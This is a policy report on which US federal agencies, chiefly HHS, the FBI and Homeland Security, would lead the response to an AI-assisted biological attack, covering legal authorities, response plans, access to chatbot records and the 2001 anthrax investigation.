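# Which US agencies would lead the response to an AI-enabled biological incident

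## What the rules say about who leads a biological response

No single US agency is in charge of biological emergencies. State, local, tribal and territorial health departments hold most of the legal powers and normally run the response. Federal agencies join when an outbreak is too big for those departments or may have been caused deliberately. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then leads on medicine and public health, the FBI leads the criminal investigation, and the Department of Homeland Security coordinates federal help across agencies. The main guide to how these roles fit together is the *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of Homeland Security. Many of the laws and presidential directives it rests on date from the decade after September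 2001, long before commercial AI models could give technical help.

An AI-enabled biological incident is a biological attack, attempt or accident in which an AI model materially helped the person responsible. Relying on a model for weeks to plan an attack counts as material help, but once asking a chatbot what a virus is does not. How much the model added to what the person could have done without it, usually called uplift, is a separate question and harder to answer, because a long chat history shows that a suspect used a model but not whether he needed it.

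The example case from here on is invented. Police arrest one suspect after a foiled or small biological attack, and the suspect's computer holds a long record of conversations with a commercial AI model. The exact biological agent and method make almost no difference to who leads. The same plans would apply whether or not a case like this has already occurred.

"Lead agency" can mean either the operational lead or the regulatory lead. The operational lead directs federal work in the days and weeks after an incident, so it needs people who can be on site the same day and must work with the legal authority it already has. The regulatory lead receives lasting power to write and enforce the rules adopted afterwards. It needs inspectors, penalties and a statute that lets it bind laboratories or companies, and Congress can give that statute to an agency that did very little during the emergency.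 In the example case, the FBI could run the whole investigation and gain no new rule to enforce, while the Commerce Department could be absent in the first week and hold power over AI developers two years later.

Nearly all the existing rules concern the operational lead. FEMA says explicitly that the annex does not change any agency's legal authorities, so an agency that leads under it gains no new regulatory power.

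### The 2003 directive and the National Response Framework

The broadest claim belongs to Homeland Security. Under Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (HSPD-5), which President George W. Bush issued in 2003, the Secretary of Homeland Security is the principal federal official for managing domestic incidents. By FEMA's summary, the Secretary coordinates federal resources for terrorist attacks, major disasters and other emergencies when any one of four conditions holds:

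- another federal agency, acting under its own authority, has asked for the Secretary's help;
- state and local authorities are overwhelmed and have asked for federal assistance;
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved;
- the President has told the Secretary to take over.

The third condition is easy to meet. Any suspected attack that makes people ill will involve both the FBI and HHS, probably on the first day, and on a literal reading that is enough. But meeting a condition does not settle what Homeland Security then does, because the Secretary has discretion over how to carry out the directive. The coordinating role also covers resources, which is less authority than commanding the people who use them, and it excludes anything that might interfere with the work of the Attorney General or the FBI Director. Under a separate paragraph of the directive, the Attorney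 General, acting through the FBI, leads the law enforcement response to terrorist threats and incidents, along with the related investigation and intelligence work.

The National Response Framework, which sits below the directive, is the government's general doctrine for disasters of every kind and size. It divides federal help into numbered Emergency Support Functions, each led by an agency. HHS leads Number 8, public health and medical services, under the Public Health Service Act. The Secretary has delegated that job to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the department's emergency preparedness arm. The department also has its own response plan, which HHS (2024) updated in March 2026. Other functions would matter in a biological attack too. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives coordinates federal help with public safety, which can include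 guarding a perimeter or enforcing a quarantine, and the Environmental Protection Agency handles contamination.

The directive concerns who coordinates the federal effort, while the framework concerns who supplies the expertise. Neither by itself settles what happens when an outbreak is also a crime.

### How the annex divides the work

The current edition of the annex dates from May 2023 and replaced versions from 2008 and 2017. It has a base plan for outbreaks of any origin and an attached "Branch 1 Plan" for intentional ones. Both plans distinguish *consequence management* (protecting health, restoring services and giving emergency relief) from *crisis management* (stopping the attacker, which includes the criminal investigation and any counterterrorism operation).

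FEMA's table of lead agencies lists HHS as the only lead for a natural outbreak inside the country. If an outbreak is deliberate, or suspected to be, HHS leads the public health response and the FBI leads the criminal investigation. If the President also declares an emergency or major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law, FEMA joins HHS as a lead for the response.

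Each agency's role begins under different conditions. HHS leads federal medical and public health support when a response requires it, and the head of ASPR decides, after consulting other agencies, whether the incident requires help from the rest of the government. The considerations include whether HHS has used up its own resources and whether the incident is likely to grow to need mass shelter, logistics or security. They also include the need to support a criminal investigation while protecting the public, and some warning signs: a confirmed human case involving a select agent (a pathogen or toxin whose possession federal law restricts), a very rare disease, or similar illnesses appearing at the same time in distant places. The HHS Secretary can also declare a public health emergency, which allows the department to relax certain legal requirements and draw on emergency funds, though the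 Secretary has broad powers to respond without a declaration.

Once ASPR decides other departments are needed, HHS notifies them and sets up a Unified Coordination Group, a joint leadership team that matches federal resources to the states' needs. The group can be as modest as a weekly meeting, or it can be a staffed operation in the HHS operations center, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or at FEMA.

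A Stafford Act declaration by the President usually triggers FEMA's role. A governor normally requests the declaration, although the President can act without a request where the main responsibility is federal. Most biological incidents never receive a declaration, and COVID-19 was the first to receive one nationwide. Under the annex, FEMA may also be asked to lead or support coordination in a complex incident without a declaration, but it is uncertain how far this option can be relied on. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* covers FEMA's practice before 2025 and raises the question of whether the agency will keep the capacity to coordinate major responses while the Trump administration and some members of Congress review its role.

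The White House is above all of these. When a biological incident needs coordination between two or more departments, the annex calls for a task force under a White House coordinator. The President also keeps broad discretion to choose an overall lead agency, so the leads in the table are best read as defaults.

### What changes when officials suspect an attack

Suspicion is enough to put the FBI in the lead, so it can take charge quickly. Under the Branch 1 Plan, federal agencies treat every suspected criminal incident involving a biological agent as intentional, and every potential act of terrorism as terrorism, until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI Director, determines otherwise. This means the FBI also decides when its lead ends. The presumption matters because a deliberate release can look exactly like a natural outbreak, and the first sign may be patients with an unexplained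 illness.

FEMA's plan, in outline, has any agency with information about a biological threat pass it to the FBI at once. The FBI then holds a Threat Credibility Evaluation, which only it may lead, to assess quickly how real and how serious the threat is. If the threat is credible, the FBI alerts Homeland Security, HHS, the Departments of Agriculture and Defense and the National Counterterrorism Center. It then activates the Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategic Group, a crisis team of officials from several agencies that works out of the FBI's operations center. FEMA staffs a unit in this group to advise on consequences for the public. Locally, an FBI On-Scene Commander runs the law enforcement response, and the site becomes a federal crime scene.

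HHS continues its work throughout, and can run its coordination group for the medical response while the FBI runs the strategic group for the investigation. The two groups are linked. Agencies can also take emergency action under their own statutes at any time, so a health official who needs to protect people from exposure does not have to wait for the FBI to finish its evaluation.

The two leads work together most closely in a joint criminal-epidemiological investigation, which the FBI and CDC decide together whether to open. Health officials give investigators patients' names and birth dates, laboratory results, and the times and places of possible exposure. Investigators tell health officials about planned searches, likely targets, and anything they have learned about the agent and how it spread. Under the plan, this exchange should begin before anyone has confirmed an attack, because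 waiting could give the outbreak time to spread and the suspect time to leave. Investigators may still withhold details that would expose an informant or a classified source.

Ordinary public health routines change as well:

- **Laboratory work.** The FBI decides where to test suspicious material. Positive results from the public health laboratory network count as preliminary for a criminal case, and samples go on to other laboratories for confirmation.
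- **Public statements.** Health officials consult the FBI before they release anything that might be sensitive for the investigation.
- **International notice.** The United States has 24 hours from federal confirmation to report certain events to the World Health Organization. In a bioterrorism case officials should coordinate with the Attorney General first.

The FBI may want to hold a building for evidence while HHS wants to clean it. The plan puts saving lives first, which settles the easy cases. It leaves the others to be worked out at the FBI's local operations center, where the two agencies are supposed to set joint priorities, and by National Security Council staff, who resolve conflicts over policy. The rules are similarly loose about who speaks to the public. FEMA calls a single federal spokesperson essential, but says the right one might come from HHS, Homeland Security, the National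 Security Council, a state or local body, "or elsewhere". The timing of the return to ordinary consequence management depends on the incident, and the FBI decides when to stand the strategic group down.

The same presumption is stricter for toxins, which are poisons of biological origin. Under FEMA's *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025), officials treat all toxin incidents as potential terrorism until the Attorney General decides otherwise. The FBI is therefore involved from the start, whereas with a pathogen someone first has to suspect a crime. The public health response is much the same in both cases.

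The base plan is for outbreaks that could overwhelm the states or significantly harm the country. The example case, a foiled attack by one person, probably falls short of that, but the Branch 1 Plan covers intentional threats and incidents of any size. With no patients, the FBI's role would be fully active, while HHS would mainly advise the FBI on the biological material.

### Where AI models come in

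The rules hardly address artificial intelligence. The annex's table of contents, glossary and list of abbreviations have no entry for it, and the table of lead agencies assigns nobody to deal with an AI model or the company behind it. The closest reference is FEMA's statement that advances in technology and scientific knowledge can lower the barrier to using biological weapons. The annex's list of agencies that may take part in the response includes only one part of the Commerce Department, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. It omits the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models by agreement with their developers.

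The toxins addendum is more recent, with a revision in February 2025. The one reason FEMA gives for that revision in its log of changes is compliance with Executive Order 14151, which ended federal diversity programs, so the revision is not evidence that planners considered AI and decided to leave it out. Like the annex, the addendum has no heading on AI in its contents. Its planning assumptions and its list of urgent questions for responders deal with detection, treatment, decontamination and preserving evidence. The closest those passages come to AI is a mention that genetic engineering could in theory produce new toxin variants and new means of dispersal.

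The omission arguably doesn't matter, at least for the investigation. A seized computer is evidence whatever is on it, and the FBI needs no special provision to read a suspect's conversations with a chatbot or to seek the matching records from the company. The Branch 1 Plan already counts private firms among the sources of threat information, and the FBI may include them in its credibility evaluation. A model developer could be included in the same way as any other company with relevant information.

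The argument is weaker for tasks that fall outside a criminal case. Someone would have to work out whether the model gave real help or only repeated what a search engine would have found, and whether other users were getting the same answers. Someone would also have to decide whether to press the developer to restrict a product that millions of people were using. These operational tasks are urgent, but the annex's table of lead agencies lists no agency for them. Another presidential order, Presidential Policy Directive 44 of 2016, provides a process for choosing a lead agency in complex incidents where neither statute nor policy identifies one. It is unclear whether the directive would apply here, because a biological attack already has two lead agencies and the AI model is only one part of the incident. In the example case, the FBI would most likely improvise, with technical help from CAISI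 or the developer.

The table gives the main duties and their legal footing as they stand in FEMA's annex.

| Duty | Agency | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| First public health response | State, local, tribal and territorial health departments | Their own public health laws |
| Federal public health and medical response | HHS, through ASPR | Public Health Service Act; Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act |
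| Criminal investigation and threat evaluation | Attorney General, through the FBI | HSPD-5 and other presidential directives |
| Coordination of federal resources | Secretary of Homeland Security | HSPD-5; Homeland Security Act of 2002 |
| Disaster assistance after a presidential declaration | FEMA | Stafford Act |
| Choice of a lead where law and policy name none | White House | Presidential Policy Directive 44 |
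| Dealing with the AI model and its developer | None in the table of lead agencies | None given there |

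## The case for the health department

If a biological attack makes people ill, the urgent work is to identify the disease, find and treat everyone at risk, and stop further spread if the disease is contagious. HHS has the legal powers and many of the federal specialists for this work, and no other federal department could easily take it over. Nobody seems to have argued publicly that HHS should lead after an AI-enabled incident specifically, so the case rests on statutes and the department's own plans.

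Section 2801 of the Public Health Service Act gives the department its lead role in health emergencies. HHS reads that role broadly, describing itself in its response plan as the lead federal agency for the public health and medical response to any release of a biological agent that affects people. Once it has the lead, it appoints the head of ASPR as Senior Response Official, who coordinates the government's response and acts as its "face and voice" with governors, Congress and the press.

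HHS's plan goes further than FEMA's annex, which doesn't specify who speaks to the public. But HHS wrote the plan to govern coordination inside its own department. Statutes, presidential directives and interagency policies override the plan where they conflict with it, and one of those directives gives the FBI its role in responding to an attack.

### The powers and what switches each one on

HHS has five main emergency powers, and each has its own legal trigger. The department can often use one without the others.

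HHS's best-known emergency power is the public health emergency declaration. Under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the Secretary can make one if, after consulting health officials, the Secretary finds that a disease presents an emergency or that an emergency otherwise exists. The statute gives bioterrorist attacks as an example. The Secretary does not need a governor's request or the President's approval. The declaration lets HHS make grants, sign contracts and fund investigations into the cause and treatment of the disease. HHS can also let states reassign staff whose salaries come from certain federal health programs. There is an emergency fund, but it holds only what Congress puts into it. HHS can relax Medicare, Medicaid and medical privacy rules only if the President has also declared an emergency or disaster.

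Federal quarantine needs no emergency declaration. Under section 361 of the same act, HHS can detain people who are arriving from abroad, moving between states, or likely to infect others who are moving between states. This power covers only diseases that the President has listed by executive order, including plague, smallpox, measles, Ebola and pandemic influenza. Anthrax is not on the list, but quarantine would do little good against it because it rarely spreads from person to person. A new contagious disease might not match any entry, and the President would then have to amend the order before HHS could detain people for it.

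The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, can authorize emergency use of an unapproved drug, vaccine or test. First, the Secretary of HHS, Homeland Security or Defense must determine that a threat of a kind listed in the statute exists or may exist. Only the HHS Secretary can then declare that the threat justifies emergency use. The FDA decides on each product and can authorize it only if no adequate approved alternative is available.

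Companies and clinicians may hesitate to supply or use a new medical product for fear of lawsuits. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, the Secretary can issue a declaration that protects them from certain legal claims over covered products. People seriously injured by a covered product can seek compensation from a federal fund instead. The Secretary can issue this declaration without any other declaration in place. It covers medical products used against the threat, so it would not protect an AI company whose model had helped the attacker.

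The last power is control of the Strategic National Stockpile, which ASPR runs and stocks with antibiotics, antitoxins, vaccines and medical equipment. A governor or senior health official requests supplies through the HHS operations center, and four large cities can apply directly. HHS says a conference call with everyone involved should generally take place within 15 minutes of the request. ASPR then considers what the state already has, what is available commercially and what other places have requested, and it may find supplies elsewhere instead of shipping its own. A request can also be for a single patient, such as one natural case of anthrax or botulism for which, in HHS's example, the stockpile has the only treatment.

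The main argument for HHS is that it has the necessary legal powers, such as authorizing drugs and imposing quarantines. The FBI and FEMA can do neither, although FEMA can pay for and transport supplies. Any agency placed above HHS would still have to ask it to use these powers. This is a strong reason for HHS to run the medical response, but a weaker reason for it to direct everything else, since it keeps these powers whoever is in overall charge.

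### How ASPR and the CDC would divide the work

ASPR coordinates the department's response when three or more HHS divisions have overlapping roles. An attack with casualties would probably meet that test on the first day, because the CDC would track the disease, the FDA would consider treatments and ASPR would send supplies.

Under the HHS plan, the CDC is mainly responsible for tracking the disease. It leads on surveillance, assessing public health needs, and telling the public about health risks. It also confirms that dangerous pathogens in research laboratories remain secure during a disaster. ASPR is mainly responsible for care. It leads on adding hospital capacity, moving and treating patients, providing equipment and supplies, and managing the dead.

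The two share some duties. Both advise state health officials, and a stockpile request can go through either one's operations center. The CDC's center is especially suited to threats such as anthrax or smallpox that need expert clinical advice. Public communication also involves the department's public affairs staff, who coordinate its messages overall.

According to HHS, the March 2026 update only revised the plan's title and terminology to match executive orders and made minor editorial changes, so the division of work dates from 2024, before the department began to reorganize. The plan also still allows senior HHS and FEMA officials to jointly lead a national response, an arrangement from COVID-19, when FEMA took over the operational lead in 2020.

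### ASPR since the 2025 reorganization

In March 2025 HHS announced that it would transfer ASPR to the CDC, according to the Congressional Research Service. Owermohle, then at the health news site STAT, reported that about 1,000 emergency response workers were in limbo, with orders to work out over a weekend how to break up their agency. In NOTUS's *A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response*, two former ASPR employees and a former senior HHS official warned that the reorganization could seriously impede the agency's work.

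The transfer does not seem to have gone through. Grantmakers In Health (2025) found that the department's changes were at varying stages in September 2025. ASPR was still a separate division on January 12, 2026, according to *Read the plan* (2026), a commentary on the agency's new strategy. ASPR's acting head also presented the agency's own budget request for 2027 in its *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), and in the summer of 2026 the Senate considered separate nominees to lead ASPR and the CDC.

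ASPR's money is also largely intact for now. The final operating plan from ASPR (2026) gives it $3.69 billion for fiscal year 2026, slightly more than the year before. How it divides that money is more revealing:

| Purpose | Fiscal year 2026, $ million |
|---|---|
| Developing and buying medical products | 3,208 |
| of which the Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 |
| Operations, preparedness and emergency response | 485 |
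| of which grants to prepare hospitals | 240 |
| of which the National Disaster Medical System | 77 |
| of which preparedness and emergency operations | 31 |

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) spends about 87 percent of its budget on developing and buying medical products such as drugs and vaccines. The National Disaster Medical System, which provides medical staff and helps move patients in emergencies, receives about 2 percent. Because ASPR's response budget is small by comparison, its usefulness in an attack would depend heavily on whether the right treatment already existed.

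Future funding is less secure. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* includes proposed cuts to medical products, health care readiness and the National Disaster Medical System. Yet in July 2026 federal health agencies estimated that developing and supplying medical products against such threats would cost $53.5 billion over three years. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported that flat funding would provide $20 billion.

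The figure of 1,000 staff at ASPR dates from around the start of the reorganization, and the agency may well be smaller now. HHS as a whole has lost about 18,000 full-time equivalent employees since January 2025, including 3,000 at the CDC, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *Highlights of the Administration's FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

### The select agent program

The emergency powers deal with the attack itself. HHS already has a system for lasting rules, the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the restrictions on select agents. Congress strengthened it after the anthrax letters of 2001. The CDC runs the program for agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture runs it for those that threaten animals or plants. Laboratories that hold agents threatening both can register with either agency.

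Under 42 CFR part 73, anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a human select agent must register first, including universities, companies and government laboratories. Each registrant must name a Responsible Official to answer for compliance, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. The law bars several groups from access, including fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions. A registration lasts up to three years. Diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample are exempt if they report it and promptly transfer or destroy it. The rules also exempt small quantities of toxins.

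Inspectors can visit before a laboratory is registered and without warning afterwards. They check its containment equipment, working practices, physical security, emergency plans and staff training. They also examine records of what the laboratory holds and who has had access. A laboratory needs approval before it sends a select agent elsewhere, and it must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

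HHS can suspend or revoke a registration, which stops the work. The statute also sets civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, and the government raises those limits for inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration carries up to five years in prison. People in the excluded groups face up to ten years for possession.

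HHS has an advantage as regulatory lead because it already has a list of select agents, a registration system, inspectors and penalties. After an incident, it could amend existing rules while another agency was still asking Congress for authority. But the select agent program regulates materials, so it doesn't cover asking a chatbot for information about them. Inspectors also visit only the laboratories they know about, so they would miss someone working illegally at home in secret.

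### Objections to an HHS lead

HHS's record is the obvious problem. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, added the department's leadership of public health emergencies to its High Risk List. The Associated Press (2022) reported that GAO's criticism extended to potential bioterror attacks. GAO uses the list to alert Congress to activities that need special attention, though being listed carries no immediate penalty. HHS's leadership of public health emergencies was still on the list in July 2026, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report on disease surveillance.

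GAO found that HHS had fallen short in five areas: clear roles, complete and consistent data, clear communication, transparency and accountability, and understanding what its partners can and cannot do. Clear roles would probably matter most here, because HHS would be handling the incident with the FBI from the start.

More recent findings suggest slow progress. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) shows that HHS had implemented four of the 35 priority recommendations GAO identified in May 2025. GAO has added seven more, bringing the number still open to 38. Some concern Medicare and Medicaid, but others bear directly on an attack. GAO found that the CDC does not collect information on whether the states and cities it funds can meet preparedness standards, which is a serious gap because those places handle the first response. In February, GAO's separate *Public Health Preparedness*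 (2026) reported almost $900 million in preparedness awards for fiscal year 2024 through two HHS programs. GAO has recommended that ASPR and the CDC find a way to coordinate the two programs.

HHS has also left its strongest leadership power unused. By law, it can make agreements that give it operational control of other agencies' emergency medical staff and equipment. GAO's *Exploring HHS Interagency Agreements* reports that HHS officials said the department had never done so and that existing national guidance was enough to coordinate a response. They may be right, but because the power is unused, nobody knows how well HHS would direct other agencies if it had to.

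A defender of HHS could reply that GAO was judging the department's role in events such as the H1N1 pandemic, Ebola and major hurricanes, while a foiled or small attack might need only a few CDC scientists, a local health department and one shipment of antibiotics. That reply is fair for the example case but weak for an outbreak that spreads, when federal leadership would matter most.

The department has lost staff and leaders since the high-risk designation. The CDC had no permanent director from August 2025, and by February 2026 it was on its second acting director under the current Secretary, according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Director Bhattacharya to Temporarily Run CDC After Shakeup* (2026). In July a Senate committee approved Erica Schwartz to lead the CDC and Sean Kaufman to lead ASPR. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Schwartz as CDC director,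 but it lists Kaufman as ASPR's principal deputy and nobody in ASPR's top post.

Senator Bill Cassidy, the committee's chairman, said he had received assurances that Kaufman would stay out of vaccine policy because of his past remarks on immunization, according to Owermohle (2026), in *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote*. This unusual condition matters because ASPR funds vaccine development, and HHS would present its head as the public face of a biological response. If the response depended on a vaccine, someone else would have to make some of the most important decisions.

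HHS's defenders can say that giving another agency the lead would not produce more epidemiologists. The remaining experts would still work at HHS, and the new lead agency would depend on them just as much. This is probably their best reply, though it supports rebuilding HHS more than putting it in charge as it is.

The department's lack of power over model developers is a harder objection to answer. None of its emergency powers lets it order a company to hand over chat records, restrict a model or change how the model answers biology questions. The FDA regulates software as a medical device only when the maker intends it for a medical purpose, which usually excludes general-purpose chatbots.

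HHS would have difficulty relying on section 361, which also allows regulations to prevent the spread of communicable disease, because the Supreme Court has read it narrowly. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Court blocked the CDC's use of the section to halt evictions during COVID-19, reasoning that the power covers measures directly related to stopping disease, such as inspection, fumigation and the destruction of contaminated goods. A rule about what an AI model may output to users would be at least as far from those examples as an eviction ban.

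HHS can still argue that caring for patients in the first week does not require anyone to regulate the model's developer. Its scientists could also help the FBI judge how much the model helped the attacker, starting with whether its advice was correct. HHS would then be a useful adviser on the AI side of the incident, but it would have no authority to act on that advice itself.

### What HHS would do in the example case

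If police foiled the attack and nobody was ill, the FBI could ask HHS for help, and a request from another federal agency is enough to activate the department's response plan. CDC specialists would advise on the seized material and who might have come into contact with it. Health departments would look for unexplained illness nearby. If the material was a select agent, staff from the federal select agent program would check whether the suspect or any employer was registered, and whether a laboratory had reported a loss. The Secretary would have little reason to declare a public health emergency.

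If a small attack made people sick, the rest of the department would join the response. The CDC would trace the outbreak and advise doctors, and ASPR would arrange supplies from the stockpile if local hospitals lacked the right treatment.

After an incident, HHS could write some rules without a new statute. It could add the pathogen to the select agent list, or tighten security and inspection requirements for registered laboratories, coordinating with the Department of Agriculture on agents they both regulate. It could also attach conditions to some of the research it funds, within the limits of its grant laws. It probably could not require every company that makes custom DNA to screen its customers, because the select agent law covers listed agents and certain genetic material derived from them, and most orders involve neither. HHS would need new authority from Congress to impose binding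 rules on AI model developers.

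## The case for the FBI

Preparing a biological attack is a federal crime, so the FBI can act before anyone falls ill. After an arrest, it controls the suspect, the scene and the evidence. In an AI-enabled incident, the evidence includes the record of the suspect's prompts and the model's responses. Any other agency investigating the model's role would have to start with that record and would probably have to get it from the FBI.

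An attack would probably be small, which also strengthens the case for the FBI. In the years after September 11, 2001, terrorists only experimented with crude, low-lethality weapons of mass destruction, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026). A small attack by one person would look more like a murder case than a pandemic, and the investigation would be the largest part of the federal response. The FBI does not appear to have claimed responsibility for AI-enabled incidents as a separate category, so its case rests on criminal law and its general role in counterterrorism.

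### The crimes and who investigates them

The main offense is in section 175 of the federal criminal code, which dates from the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. It covers anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison, including for attempts, threats and conspiracies. A lesser offense, with a maximum of ten years, covers possessing an agent or toxin of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

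Section 2332a makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, or to attempt, threaten or conspire to use one. Any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin counts, with no minimum number of casualties. The law allows the death penalty if someone dies.

A criminal case depends heavily on the suspect's purpose, because a researcher and a poisoner could have the same vial. Prosecutors can use a long chat record to show what the suspect meant to do with it, so the record is more useful to them than to doctors. But talking to a chatbot about an attack is not automatically a crime. An attempt requires a substantial step towards the act, and a conspiracy requires at least two people, so someone who plotted only with a chatbot has not committed conspiracy.

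Both offenses are on the list of federal crimes of terrorism, and both HSPD-5 and Justice Department regulations give the FBI the lead on those crimes. The legal definition of terrorism also requires an aim to influence the government or retaliate against it. Someone who poisoned coworkers over a grudge might fall outside that definition, but the weapons offenses could still apply and the FBI could still investigate. Very minor cases may belong to local police. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the parallel chemical weapons law to a woman who had tried to injure a romantic rival with irritant chemicals.

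### How the FBI gets chat records

The suspect's computer may hold only some of the evidence. Many chatbot companies store conversations on their servers, and they may also have payment details, login times, linked accounts and internal warnings from their safety systems.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out how investigators obtain this kind of material from service providers. They would normally proceed in stages:

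1. A preservation request makes the provider keep existing records for 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90. It needs no judge.
2. A subpoena obtains basic account information, such as the user's name, payment method and session times.
3. A warrant obtains the conversations themselves. A judge must find probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime, but can approve the warrant by telephone, so this can take hours instead of days. A court can also forbid the company to tell the user.

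The act also lets a provider hand over conversations without a warrant if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The FBI can ask for this but cannot order it. This emergency exception would matter most in the first hours, before agents know whether the suspect had accomplices or left material elsewhere. Once he is in custody and the material is secure, it is harder to argue that there is an emergency, and agents would need a warrant.

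Whether the act covers chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it for messages between people and for remote data storage, but a chatbot user is talking to the company's own software. Investigators would be safest getting a warrant anyway, which would also meet the Fourth Amendment's requirements. If the act doesn't apply, neither does its ban on disclosure, so developers would have more freedom to volunteer records.

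Federal investigators have already used AI chat records in an attack case. After the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, an FBI affidavit cited questions about explosives that the bomber had asked an AI chat application.

Voluntary disclosure is less dependable, since the company has to recognize the danger and decide to report it. OpenAI said that in 2025 it banned the account of the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It did not alert the police then because it judged that the activity fell short of its threshold for a referral. If a suspect runs a downloaded model on his own computer, the developer has no conversations to disclose, so the seized computer may hold the only record.

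### The WMD Directorate in 2026

The FBI created its Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Directorate in 2006 to bring together its investigators, intelligence analysts and scientists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear cases. HSToday's *Susan Ferensic Named Assistant Director of FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate* shows that the directorate had its own assistant director under Director Christopher Wray.

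The FBI's WMD Directorate seems to have lost its separate status. The budget request that the FBI (2026) sent to Congress in March describes a "Weapons of Mass Destruction Program" inside the Counterterrorism Division and doesn't list a WMD Directorate among the headquarters divisions. The program still claims to lead the government's law enforcement and domestic intelligence work against such weapons. Being part of the Counterterrorism Division may make it easier to run a terrorism case, but the program's head probably has less direct access to the FBI director.

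The FBI has long had at least one WMD coordinator in each of its 56 field offices. This agent gets to know local hospitals, universities, laboratories and fire departments before an incident, and is usually the one they call about a suspicious sample or customer. The coordinator also connects the FBI with public health staff in a joint investigation. The FBI and CDC have trained their staff together for these investigations, which can include joint interviews. An epidemiologist might ask a patient where he ate and when he first felt ill, while the agent might ask who else was there and whether anything seemed odd. Interviewing the patient together spares him from repeating himself and reduces the risk of conflicting accounts.

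It is unclear how many people do this work, because the FBI's budget request gives no separate headcount for the WMD program. The bureau has 34,442 funded positions for fiscal year 2026, including 12,902 agents, according to the FBI's *FY 2027 Budget Request at a Glance*. Its counterterrorism and counterintelligence budget covers 12,996 of those positions. The bureau is asking for more staff in 2027, but the only counterterrorism increase it proposes is for security at the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics.

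Many employees have also moved to other work. Records obtained by The Intercept (2026) show that 279 FBI personnel were working on immigration in January 2025 and more than 6,500 by that September. *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (Lucas, 2026) linked cuts in counterintelligence to the administration's focus on immigration and violent crime. Sources in *Kash Patel gutted FBI counterintelligence team tasked with tracking Iranian threats* (Rabinowitz, 2026) said that many offices in the Justice Department's National Security Division, whose prosecutors handle terrorism cases, have lost at least half their employees. The FBI responded that it had teams across the country and was ready to mobilize them.

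After an attack, the FBI would surely pull agents off other cases, and it could assign hundreds to the investigation. But it would have a much harder time quickly finding specialists who understand both pathogens and criminal evidence.

### The anthrax letters

The FBI's biggest biological case began in the fall of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people became ill and five died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut.

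The FBI and the CDC worked on the case together, with some friction. The FBI sent the Daschle letter to the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where scientists found a fine powder that spread easily through the air. Health officials later complained that such findings reached them too slowly. Senate staff received antibiotics quickly after an aide opened the letter, but the Washington mail center that had processed it stayed open for six more days, and two of the center's workers died. The CDC was also partly to blame, because it had assumed that a sealed envelope would not leak enough spores to endanger the people sorting it.

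The investigation lasted more than eight years. According to the Justice Department's 2010 summary, it involved 600,000 hours of work, over 10,000 interviews and 80 searches. For a long time the best-known suspect was Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the Army laboratory but was not responsible for the attacks. Attorney General John Ashcroft called him a "person of interest" in 2002. Hatfill sued, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

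By then investigators had shifted their focus to Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the same laboratory and had helped the FBI analyze evidence in the case. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone.

Part of that evidence was genetic. The spores in the letters included a few variants with distinctive mutations, and scientists developed tests for four of them. They tested more than 1,000 laboratory samples of the same anthrax strain. Eight samples contained all four variants, and the FBI traced all eight to a flask Ivins was responsible for.

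The National Academies reviewed the science at the FBI's request. Their 2011 report found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source. But it found the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The spores in the letters could not have come straight from the flask, so someone must have grown at least one more batch. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the case against Ivins, such as his late nights in the laboratory. The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone.

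The example case should go faster than the 2001 anthrax case because the FBI would begin with a suspect and a record of his plans, and it had neither in 2001. If a suspect were still at large, though, the anthrax case would be a better guide to how long the investigation could take.

### Two laboratories that nobody was watching

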